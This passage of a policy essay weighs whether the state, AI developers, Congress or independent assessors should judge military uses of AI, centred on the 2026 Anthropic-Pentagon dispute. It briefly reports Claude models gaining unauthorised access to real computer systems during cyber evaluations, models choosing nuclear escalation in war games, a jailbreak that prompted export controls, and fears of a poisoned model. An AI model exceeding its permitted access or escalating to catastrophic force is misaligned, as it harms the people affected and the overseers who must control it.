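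Michael's account of the talks suggests that the two sides meant different things by surveillance. SecurityWeek quotes him complaining that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, notes that US law lets the government buy huge amounts of data about people and analyse it with AI, even if the result is mass surveillance. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that, over two and a half years, its analysts had searched commercially bought records of where Americans' phones had been for five investigations, without getting warrants. That is far from mass surveillance, but it shows that the department's idea of lawful surveillance is wider than Parnell's assurance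 implied.

Leamer argues that Congress, the executive branch and the public should debate the use of AI in warfare, and that a company's compliance office shouldn't settle it. That is a good argument about who should close a gap in the law. Until Congress acts, though, the executive, which is also the developers' customer, decides how to use the gap.

### The complaint of November 2026

By November, Michael was objecting to more than the two prohibitions. On 20 November, he told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms forbid customers to use its software for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". He argued that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so a product they can't use for their work is a risk to that chain.

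This conflicts with other descriptions of the terms. According to RedState, Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the founders' letter, the company's prospectus says that the usage policy bars fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Michael may have been referring to a different contract. A weapons maker that bought ordinary commercial access would presumably come under Anthropic's commercial policy, which is stricter than the one it wrote for the Pentagon. In that case his complaint could fairly describe what contractors face but be misleading about what Anthropic offered the Pentagon. Anthropic could also have changed its terms after the talks collapsed. The public statements don't show which explanation is right.

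If Michael's description is accurate, the case for state judgement is stronger. A ban on all weapons development would prevent a contractor from using Claude to make a drone more reliable or a missile more accurate, which is ordinary, lawful work for defence suppliers. Amodei's argument that Claude isn't reliable enough to launch attacks by itself wouldn't justify such a ban, because engineers check and test a design before anyone uses it. Even so, the Pentagon could tell its contractors to use a different model.

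### Command over use and the work of measurement

A general can have the authority to order a drone strike without knowing how much a model improves the drone. The size of the uplift is a question of fact, and a president can be wrong about it.

Amodei relied on this difference in a January email to Michael, writing that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that the company wasn't questioning the Pentagon's operational expertise. The Internet Governance Project goes further. It accepts that the Pentagon has a legitimate worry about restrictions built into Claude, but argues that companies should have a larger role in governing their systems because they know them in more detail than governments do.

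Leamer's examples suggest a reply. Ford presumably knew more than the War Department about building bombers on an assembly line, but that gave it no say over where they flew. A government can ask a supplier for what it knows, as military lawyers do in a weapons review, and it can test the product itself, as the Pentagon tests each new Claude model. The supplier then provides evidence, and the state decides what to do about it. This reply works for decisions about use, and probably also for the threshold where a country's own soldiers are concerned. On this view, though, someone outside the government may still have to do part of the measuring.

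If the state makes the judgement, it needs suppliers to be honest about their products' weaknesses. Anthropic's usage policy describes the prohibited uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". A company that expects the government to punish it for insisting on such a limit may be less willing to disclose weaknesses in future. Supporters of state authority can avoid this problem by defending the Pentagon's right to change suppliers without defending the use of a security designation against a supplier that disagrees.

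### Customers outside the chain of command

The argument from civilian command applies only to one of a developer's customers, the military that the president commands. He doesn't command pipeline firms, hobbyists or foreign armies, so a state that wants to judge uplift for them needs another source of authority.

American companies can refuse defence work or attach conditions to it unless a specific law compels them, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does for telecommunications firms in some intelligence work. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), contrasts this with China, where the law requires companies to support the state's objectives.

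Export law gives the US government considerable power over everyone else. According to Masnick (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, shortly after their release, and Anthropic shut down access to both. Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, had been open to anyone, while Mythos 5 was open only to vetted companies. The government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told it about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards.

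This episode counters the objection that state judgement covers only the armed forces. The state also relied heavily on companies to put its judgement into effect. Amazon supplied the warning, Anthropic carried out the shutdown, and the safeguards that failed were the developer's. The administration thus wants developers to restrict what civilians can do with a model but objects when they restrict what soldiers can do.

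That position is consistent if the law gives the government the right to choose in both cases. But supporters then have to defend export controls as good law, with proper limits and review, because the argument about the president's command of the army doesn't justify those controls.

### Bombers and language models

Leamer's comparison with Ford seems easy to object to, because Ford couldn't change a bomber once it left Willow Run, whereas an AI company keeps releasing new versions of its product. Michael has made a similar point in the government's favour. In a podcast interview that Fortune reported in March, he worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military.

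The objection is weaker than it looks because the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it. A new model is therefore more like a new type of aircraft than an automatic software update. The same tests give Michael less reason to fear poisoning. It's hard for supporters of state judgement to argue both that the supplier resembles Ford and that it can secretly interfere with its product.

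The comparison is weaker on who designs the product. Ford mass-produced the B-24, a bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed for the US Army's air force. Rostoum notes that the Pentagon historically built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production, while private firms with global shareholders and their own policies now develop the leading AI models. Claude's makers shaped its behaviour for customers in general and trained it to refuse some requests, a tendency the B-24 did not have.

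Thayer would say this makes state control more necessary. He argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology can endanger an operation without meaning any harm. He is right about the risk, but with this reply he would abandon part of the original argument. That is because the history of earlier weapons can't settle who should control AI models if the models differ from those weapons in this respect.

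Aircraft makers have also always set some limits. A flight manual gives a maximum speed and load, and this isn't seen as interfering with military command. Amodei's claim that Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons resembles such a limit. The state's best response is that a manual only warns. A commander who must exceed the maximum load to evacuate wounded soldiers can do so and answer for it afterwards, but overriding a contractual prohibition would breach the contract. The Pentagon and Anthropic could have replaced the ban on autonomous weapons with a documented warning that a commander may override with stated reasons. This would have preserved civilian command and passed on the developer's knowledge, although Anthropic would have lost the firm prohibition it wanted.

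The same solution wouldn't have worked for surveillance, because Amodei's main objection there was to a gap in the law, which no warning about the product could fill. A flight manual has no clause equivalent to the surveillance prohibition, and Leamer's comparison is strongest on that point.

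## The case for developers judging and restricting military uses themselves

Anthropic could have warned the Pentagon about Claude's weaknesses and left the decision to its officers. It refused two uses instead. To defend that choice as a rule for all developers, someone has to show why a company should act before any state has approved or forbidden a use. The argument has five premises:

1. A developer learns how its model fails before its customers do.
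2. It is free to decline a sale, or to sell for some purposes and not others.
3. A use can be lawful and still be unsafe or wrong.
4. The law changes more slowly than the models.
5. Some harms are permanent by the time a state responds.

If all five hold, a developer that sees a serious danger in a military use should restrict it at once and keep the restriction until the danger passes or the law deals with it.

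### From the model's failures to a refusal

Amodei's argument about weapons relies on the developer's knowledge of its models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to American defence but, as in his emails to Michael, considers today's models too unreliable to run them. A developer is well placed to know this because it has trained the model and seen it fail in testing. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. But the incidents also show that a developer may learn of a failure only after it has happened, and a failure in a hacking test doesn't reveal how a model would choose targets.

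The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites war games in which models including Claude and ChatGPT resorted to nuclear weapons almost every time. I take this as a reason for caution about AI judgement in general, not as a finding about targeting, because playing a head of government in a simulated crisis is very different from steering a drone.

Hardly anyone disputes that a developer may decline a sale, and Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may likewise choose contractors who share its vision. He also refused only two uses of Anthropic's models, rather than refusing to supply the Pentagon at all. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he promised to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch. He added that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that Anthropic's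 exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Michael's missile scenario complicates that distinction, because an officer asking for an exception during an attack would have drawn the company into an operational decision.

The claim that a lawful use may be unsafe is easier to defend than the claim that it may be morally wrong. A weapon can pass a legal review and then hit the wrong building. The Pentagon can answer that its directive requires realistic testing, so a developer's refusal adds protection only where those tests miss something. Amodei's other claim, that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, is a moral one, and knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority on it.

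The United Nations' guidance for companies gives that moral claim some support. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, wrote the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by others, including companies, and companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights. That responsibility "exists independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations and goes beyond obeying national law. In armed conflict, companies should also respect international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight.

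Ruggie says a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. He says it should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship, including one with a state body, even if it did not contribute to that harm. Under these principles, a developer that sold a model for mass surveillance could not excuse itself by showing that the surveillance was legal.

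However, the Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, and Ruggie warns companies not to undermine states' ability to meet their own obligations. The principles replaced an earlier UN draft that would have given companies the same range of human rights duties as states, which won little support from governments. So they don't put companies in the state's place. They don't require pacifism either, since humanitarian law allows attacks on enemy soldiers, and a developer would struggle to find a reason in Ruggie to refuse work on an accurate anti-tank missile. The principles support Anthropic's refusal on surveillance well, but they support its refusal on autonomous weapons only if the weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, which again depends on the model.

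Surveillance is also Amodei's example of law falling behind. The government can already buy data about Americans without a warrant, and he warns that a capable model could assemble harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. Amodei notes that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the purchases. But Congress knew about the practice and didn't stop it, so a supporter of the Pentagon could argue that it chose to allow the purchases. A better reply for Amodei would be that the purchases mattered less when few agencies could analyse the data at that scale, so any choice Congress made was about a less powerful form of surveillance.

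Developers have reason to act quickly when a military use could cause irreversible harm, because they can lift a prohibition in a day. Ruggie judges the severity of a harm partly by whether it can be remedied, and civilian deaths are the clearest example of harm that can't be. States often act late, as when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release. But a refusal can also lead to deaths, for example if a missile defence fails without the model. The argument is therefore strongest where a temporary refusal would do little harm.

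The argument that the law lags behind AI justifies a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. If Congress debated a military use and approved it, the developer could no longer make that argument, though it would still be free to decline and could still object on moral grounds.

### What the four companies prohibit

Developers have not all drawn the same lines, and most have redrawn them since 2024.

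| Company | Public rules on weapons | What has changed since 2024 | Position with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed ban on weapons work, including targeting software and arming drones | A short ban became a long one | Insisted on two prohibitions; the Pentagon excluded it |
| OpenAI | Ban on weapons work; national security uses need approval | Dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
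| Google | General commitment to human oversight and international law | Dropped its pledge not to build weapons in February 2025 | Subject to Hegseth's order for "any lawful use" terms |
| xAI | Ban on developing biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction (2025 policy) | Became a Pentagon supplier in July 2025 | Subject to the same order |

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 forbids customers from designing weapons, writing software for targeting or fire control, or putting weapons on drones. Its section on surveillance also forbids "battlefield management". Michael's complaint that month was therefore accurate about the commercial terms, under which a contractor with ordinary access could not use Claude to develop a missile. The contractor could still use it for payroll, because Anthropic restricts uses rather than industries.

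The drone engineer could ask Claude for help with a drone that inspects pipelines, but not with the same aircraft if she planned to arm it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic's weapons rules now explicitly cover guidance and control software. Her code would be nearly the same for both projects, so Anthropic would have to rely on what she disclosed or what its monitoring detected.

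Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) already banned producing and designing weapons, listed battlefield management, and let the company write different terms for governments. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that by spring 2026 Anthropic had added clauses on delivery systems and on getting round export and licensing rules. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications and attributes some of the new examples to misuse the company had seen in weapons development and surveillance.

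The terms for governments are harder to follow. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated a week after the company sued the Pentagon, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what selected agencies may do and keeps the bans on designing or using weapons. The Pentagon's terms were looser, and readers could not tell from the help page how much Anthropic had agreed to.

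OpenAI moved from a ban to a system of permissions. Until January 2024, it prohibited military use and weapons development. When it rewrote the rules, it told The Washington Times (2024) that customers still could not use its tools to develop weapons, but that some national security uses fitted its mission. A later version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* named conventional weapons and required the company's approval for national security work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, extends the approval rule to law enforcement and lets OpenAI grant exceptions to particular partners.

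Its Pentagon contract is one such arrangement. The main clause, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so that clause alone would leave room for a weapon that had passed the senior reviews. OpenAI claims that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they change. The clause gives a date for the directive but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that requires human control, so a later, looser policy might still count.

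OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It runs the model only in the cloud, operates its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff working alongside the government. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model to run on the device itself. That is probably true of a drone that loses its signal, but less clearly true of a missile battery with a secure data link. Still, OpenAI can see and block some uses, whereas Anthropic could do neither once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems.

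Google made the clearest promise in 2018. After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it published principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance tools that violated international norms. It removed that list in February 2025 and committed instead to human oversight, due diligence and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new wording resembles Ruggie's approach, in which a company examines its effects case by case. Under it, outsiders can no longer cite a weapons contract as proof that Google has broken its promise.

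### Whether a refusal changes anything

OpenAI had its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and in May 2026 the Pentagon signed contracts with other companies for AI on classified systems. Scott Rutter, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, argues in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that when one vendor declines, the government's requirements "migrate" to another. If so, the refusal would protect nobody even if all five premises were true.

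This objection is a claim about the baseline. Suppose the engineer now works for the army. She needs twelve weeks without a model and four with Claude. If she could finish in five with a rival's model, Anthropic's refusal delays the army by one week. If she would need ten with the best rival model, the refusal delays it by six. The more good models an army can buy, the less uplift any one of them adds, and the less a single company achieves by withholding its own.

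A refusal can therefore matter while the refusing company has a clear lead. Hegseth's praise for Claude and the military's continued use of it in the war with Iran suggest that the Pentagon saw some lead in early 2026. But if the lead is in reliability, refusing can make things worse, because an army set on building an autonomous weapon would then build it with a model that makes more mistakes. Amodei would have to answer that no current model is good enough, as he claims about frontier systems in general in his statement. If so, the substitute should fail the Pentagon's own tests, and the refusal matters only if those tests are too lenient.

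Switching takes time even when a rival is willing. OpenAI signed quickly, but signing doesn't immediately put a model on classified networks. Vetting Anthropic had taken 18 months, and Trump allowed six for phasing out Claude. Amodei gave up most of the pressure this dependence might have created when he offered support throughout the transition. That was probably right, since using it would have put soldiers at risk over a contract term and proved Michael's point about vendors. The two refused uses are delayed until another company supplies them. The delay is useful only if somebody uses the time, for instance if Congress closes the gap on purchased data.

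Other companies might also copy the refusal. OpenAI claims the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that some observers doubted the lines meant much, since Hegseth was unlikely to have given OpenAI what he had just refused Anthropic. On 2 March OpenAI added contract language barring deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data, and announced that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) reports that the additions followed widespread criticism that the contract was vague, and it doubts that they fixed the problem.

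The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new clauses leave room for argument, but OpenAI obtained a written limit on the practice Amodei had used as his example. Nobody can show that Anthropic's refusal caused this, because OpenAI was also answering its own critics. But the refusal had made purchased data a public issue a few days earlier, and I think it's more likely than not that it helped. If so, it affected the terms another supplier could get, which a count of available suppliers would miss.

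A shared norm is fragile, though, because the Pentagon needs only one willing company. If five capable suppliers each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refused would be about 33 per cent, so the Pentagon would find a seller about two times in three. With ten suppliers, it would find one about nine times in ten. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, which can help a norm either spread or collapse.

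Some defenders would reply that a refusal can be right even if it doesn't reduce the total harm. Ruggie asks a company to avoid contributing to harm through its own activities, and he makes no exception for harm that a competitor would otherwise have caused. On that view, Anthropic was right to refuse even if OpenAI replaced it the same evening. This position is coherent but narrower, because it explains why the company should refuse but gives the public little reason to rely on the company for protection.

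### Unelected companies and moving lines

Rutter's other complaint is about authority. When rules for military AI come from contracts, he argues, a company's board and its founder's conscience determine the rules for everyone. Defenders of developer restrictions can reply that a company which declines a sale sets a rule only for itself. A critic also can't press this complaint and the substitution objection at full strength in the same case. If the Pentagon can replace a supplier within hours, the supplier has no meaningful veto, so the complaint about unelected power is serious only when replacement is harder and a refusal has a real effect.

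The complaint is strongest against the way Anthropic chooses its government customers. When Anthropic decides whether to relax its rules for an agency, it considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has, which means a private company is judging public institutions. But a developer that sells to many governments has to distinguish between them unless it serves all of them or none, and democratic oversight seems a better test than the size of the contract.

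The Cato Institute uses accountability to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that leaders must answer for decisions about war, and that letting AI make those decisions separates leaders from that responsibility. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of the use of force, but it doesn't show that a supplier should be the one to insist on it.

Critics also doubt that the companies' limits will last. OpenAI and Google both dropped promises as defence work became more attractive, and Anthropic gave up most of its Pentagon restrictions during talks in autumn 2025. Rutter calls Anthropic's position risk management dressed up as moral philosophy, noting that the company accepted missile defence and cyber defence and supports a campaign of air strikes while refusing autonomous targeting. I think he is too harsh, since a person can consistently support a war and object to one way of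 fighting it. His doubt that the limits will last is better founded, because companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like.

Anthropic and OpenAI both made their bans on weapons work for ordinary customers more detailed while allowing the Pentagon more uses. The companies may believe that an army under democratic control deserves more latitude than an anonymous customer, or they may be giving a large customer better terms for commercial reasons. The published policies don't show which explanation is right.

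The last objection is that refusals may weaken the side that answers to voters. Rutter makes this argument in Small Wars Journal, writing that China's army is developing the same capabilities without equivalent ethical limits. Amodei shares much of this worry. He writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a restriction the Pentagon presumably welcomed. His two refusals differ sharply in how much they could weaken the American side. Refusing mass surveillance of Americans does almost nothing for a foreign army, and limits on such surveillance are part of what makes the American side more accountable. Refusing autonomous weapons could become a serious disadvantage if they start to work well and an adversary has them. The case for that refusal depends on how reliable the models are, so it needs regular checking.

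### Refusing a use and measuring uplift

A usage policy doesn't require that checking, because a company can refuse a use without measuring the uplift. The policies forbid the engineer's armed drone whether the model saves her eight weeks or none. They would let an army use a model to reorganise its supply convoys, with the company's approval where required, even if the change added more to its fighting strength than any drone.

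The criteria for granting exceptions don't directly measure military uplift. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, which is closer to measuring uplift, but a suitable model may add little to what an agency can already do. Anthropic's help page also limits its government exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its frontier safety framework. This is the nearest thing to a capability threshold, but the framework's tests concern dangers such as biological weapons and don't show how much a model helps an infantry battalion.

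Ruggie's principles call for due diligence, which goes beyond a list of banned uses. A company should assess the actual and potential effects of its products on human rights, act on the findings, track the results and report on them, starting as early as the drafting of contracts. A developer that did this for a military customer would have to find out what its model changes in practice. But it would still be looking for harm to people's rights, which a large gain in military strength might not involve.

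Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous systems more reliable, which could have produced some of the missing evidence, but he writes that the Pentagon didn't accept. Trials in that research could have shown how often Claude picks the wrong target. Running the same trials with crews using their existing equipment would have shown how much uplift Claude gives them.

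## The case for legislatures and independent assessors

Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted the final say on a question in which they had a stake, and some writers would give it to neither. Some of them want Congress to write the rules for military AI, and others want someone outside both the agency and the company to run or check the tests. The two proposals complement each other, because a legislature can decide how much risk is acceptable but needs someone else to measure how much a model helps a drone engineer.

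### Rules made one contract at a time

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued for legislation in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), published a week before Hegseth's deadline. He accepts that a company may choose its customers and that the military must control how it uses its tools, so the two should end their relationship if they can't agree. But he objects that a defence secretary and a chief executive were settling the limits on military AI through "ad hoc haggling", with no public input and nothing to keep those limits in place after either man left his job.

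The contracts partly support his view. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separately over limits for the same customer, and OpenAI added to its surveillance clause within days. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) argues that if pressure over a contract can remove a limit, everyone will treat the limit as negotiable. He warns that some companies may leave the federal market and others may weaken their safeguards to stay eligible.

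A company's refusal can't stop the government from using other models. According to Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. It would therefore have had models to use even if every large developer had refused. They conclude that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it needs a law against that use. They also want stronger legal protection for companies that the government tries to coerce through procurement.

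Rozenshtein asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He argues that anyone who would want that president to be free to switch suppliers should want the same freedom for the current president. Rozenshtein wants Congress to specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon must report.

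Legislation wouldn't replace contracts. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) describe procurement as the point where a state puts its laws and promises into effect, because the contract fixes what a supplier must deliver and prove. They want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. An army might announce, for example, that a drone must stay within 50 metres of its course for ten minutes after losing the satellite signal. Every supplier would negotiate from the same public text, which would address much of the complaint about haggling even before Congress acted.

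OpenAI has also moved towards this position. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses and wrote in July that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Broadband Breakfast lists the uses OpenAI has in mind as an open question.

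### The bills of 2026

Congress makes many of its rules for the Pentagon through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon itself to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and to set up a steering committee on advanced AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write into law the senior review of autonomous weapons that now exists only in the Pentagon's directive. It would also specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it chose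 targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Turning the directive into law would fix one of its weaknesses, since the Pentagon could no longer rewrite the review by itself. But the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. It would allow autonomous weapons that pass the review, which is closer to the Pentagon's position than to Anthropic's. Leaving the decision to Congress may therefore lead to looser limits than a company would set.

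Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a stronger check in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, parts of which the committee adopted. Under his bill, the military could not field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation had certified it. An independent team would first try to jam and deceive the weapon under realistic conditions. The director would have to test it again after any significant software update. The director would also publish testing standards within 18 months, unclassified as far as practicable.

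Kelly's design rules and incident reports would also cover other AI tools the Pentagon uses, so they would probably apply to a model that only suggests targets. The current directive doesn't cover such a model, and the certification requirement wouldn't either. Several of the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design", which gives the Pentagon considerable discretion. Kelly also wrote that the bill doesn't prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, so it would allow a defense against the missile attack that Michael and Amodei argued about.

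The House narrowly passed its defence bill on 22 July. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the bill includes a programme for reporting and fixing failures and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. The Senate's bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of spending. He was not objecting to the AI provisions, most of which the committee's Republican majority had taken from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

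By mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that negotiators expected to release the final text within days. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the provisions would have a good chance of returning. Until Congress passes the final text, the autonomous weapons rules are only a committee's proposal.

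Like the existing weapons reviews, these provisions wouldn't require anyone to measure uplift.

### Research centres as a check on the classified tests

Executive Order 14409 comes closer to assessing uplift, because it has the government measure how well a model can break into networks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the classified standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. If the pass mark is wrong, the person best placed to notice is the one who approved it, and no outside expert can check it.

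Liu's plan would use federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run. The Pentagon would name qualified centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. They would act as intermediaries between the developers and the deciding agencies. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when authorising cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

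The plan also covers the order's "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a new model before its general release. The government has no public criteria for choosing them, so Liu would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish some, in consultation with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The choice of partners matters for uplift because early access gives them a head start over everyone else.

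The plan would only partly meet Liu's own objection. The NSA's director would still help set the standard and have the final say, but somebody else would have seen the evidence and could object. That is an improvement, because an official who overrules an expert assessor has to explain why, at least to colleagues.

Liu concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That seems right for cyber tests that a computer can score, but it is less convincing for conventional weapons. The drone engineer needs twelve weeks without a model, so a trial comparing engineers with and without one would last at least that long, but the order gives the government no more than 30 days with a new model.

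### Benchmarks for particular weapons tasks

Gupta and Reddie want to change the test to a set of separate benchmarks for the tasks that make a system dangerous. These tasks fall under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and military functions such as target recognition. Each benchmark would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware.

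They criticise existing tests for measuring what a model knows instead of what it can do. A model may answer detailed questions about chemical precursors and still be unable to design a workable way to make the chemical. Their military tests would use aerial images or simulators. One might measure how many of the objects a system marks as targets are real targets, and how many real targets it misses, as the sensor degrades. Another might measure how often a group of drones completes its task after losing some drones.

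For the engineer's drone, such a benchmark might replay flights with the satellite signal jammed and record how far it drifts. That would test the finished software well, but it would measure uplift only if testers also ran the software she could have written without the model. The proposal calls for a comparison with existing systems mainly for new computer chips.

CAISI would run the tests on a secure, isolated part of the National AI Research Resource, a public computing programme, so that companies could submit models without exposing them to rivals. Testers would publish the overall results and how they built each benchmark, leaving out only narrow security details, so that outsiders could contest their choices. Gupta and Reddie partly recognise the drawback of publication when they warn that developers can optimise for a benchmark. An arms maker could use a good public test of target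 recognition to improve its weapons.

They would also require anyone applying to deploy or export an advanced capability to show that it doesn't "materially increase risk". They don't say how large an increase is material, so the Commerce Department would have to decide. Critics found the same gap in one developer's promise to act on "material uplift".

CAISI is also part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, so the tester and the office that sets export thresholds would both answer to the Commerce secretary. Liu's objection to the NSA's double role applies to this arrangement too, but less strongly, because different officials would do the two jobs and the public could see more of the results.

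The proposals divide the three parts of judging uplift as follows:

| Proposal | Who measures | Who sets the threshold | Who decides the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein | Not specified | Congress | Congress, through rules on what the military may buy |
| Senate committee's draft | Pentagon test office, for reliability only | Congress in general terms, the Pentagon in detail | Senior Pentagon officials, within limits set by Congress |
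| Kelly's bill | Pentagon test office and an independent team, for reliability only | Congress in general terms, the test director in detail | Test director, who can block a weapon |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres | NSA and other agencies | Agencies decide which models the order covers; developers decide on release |
| Gupta and Reddie | CAISI | Commerce Department, guided by the tests | Commerce Department, through export controls |

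### Whether Congress is fast and expert enough

A Senate committee agreed on detailed rules for autonomous weapons less than four months after Hegseth's deadline, but the bill then waited for months because of disputes over Iran and the budget. Attaching a small AI provision to the defence act helps it become law, because Congress has passed the act every year for decades, although disputes over defence can also delay it. Even if Congress had passed Kelly's bill at the end of 2026, the Pentagon could have taken until mid-2028 to publish its testing standards, by which time developers would have replaced their models several times.

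This delay does the most damage to rules that depend on how capable models are. If Congress wrote a numerical limit on uplift into law, the limit would soon be out of date. The proposed ban on AI launching nuclear weapons avoids this problem because the reasons for it don't depend much on which model is current. Congress is therefore better suited to deciding which uses to forbid and who must approve the rest than to setting numerical thresholds. It can be slow to pass bans too. Members of both parties proposed the nuclear ban in 2023, and three years later it was in a committee draft.

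Legislatures would find it harder still to judge individual cases. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the chip export bills that negotiators attached to the defence package, shows how this might work. As introduced, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports of AI chips to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress could rarely stop a sale he wanted, but it could force the department to explain the sale beforehand.

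Legislators don't need to be experts if they can rely on people who are. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's test office, but the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year. Congress can refuse the cut and would have to, because rules requiring realistic testing have little effect if the office can't afford the tests. Goussac and Boulanin add that armed forces lack skilled staff and need their own capacity to check suppliers' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded centre under the Commerce Department, partly because it could compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office.

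### Clearances, independence and money

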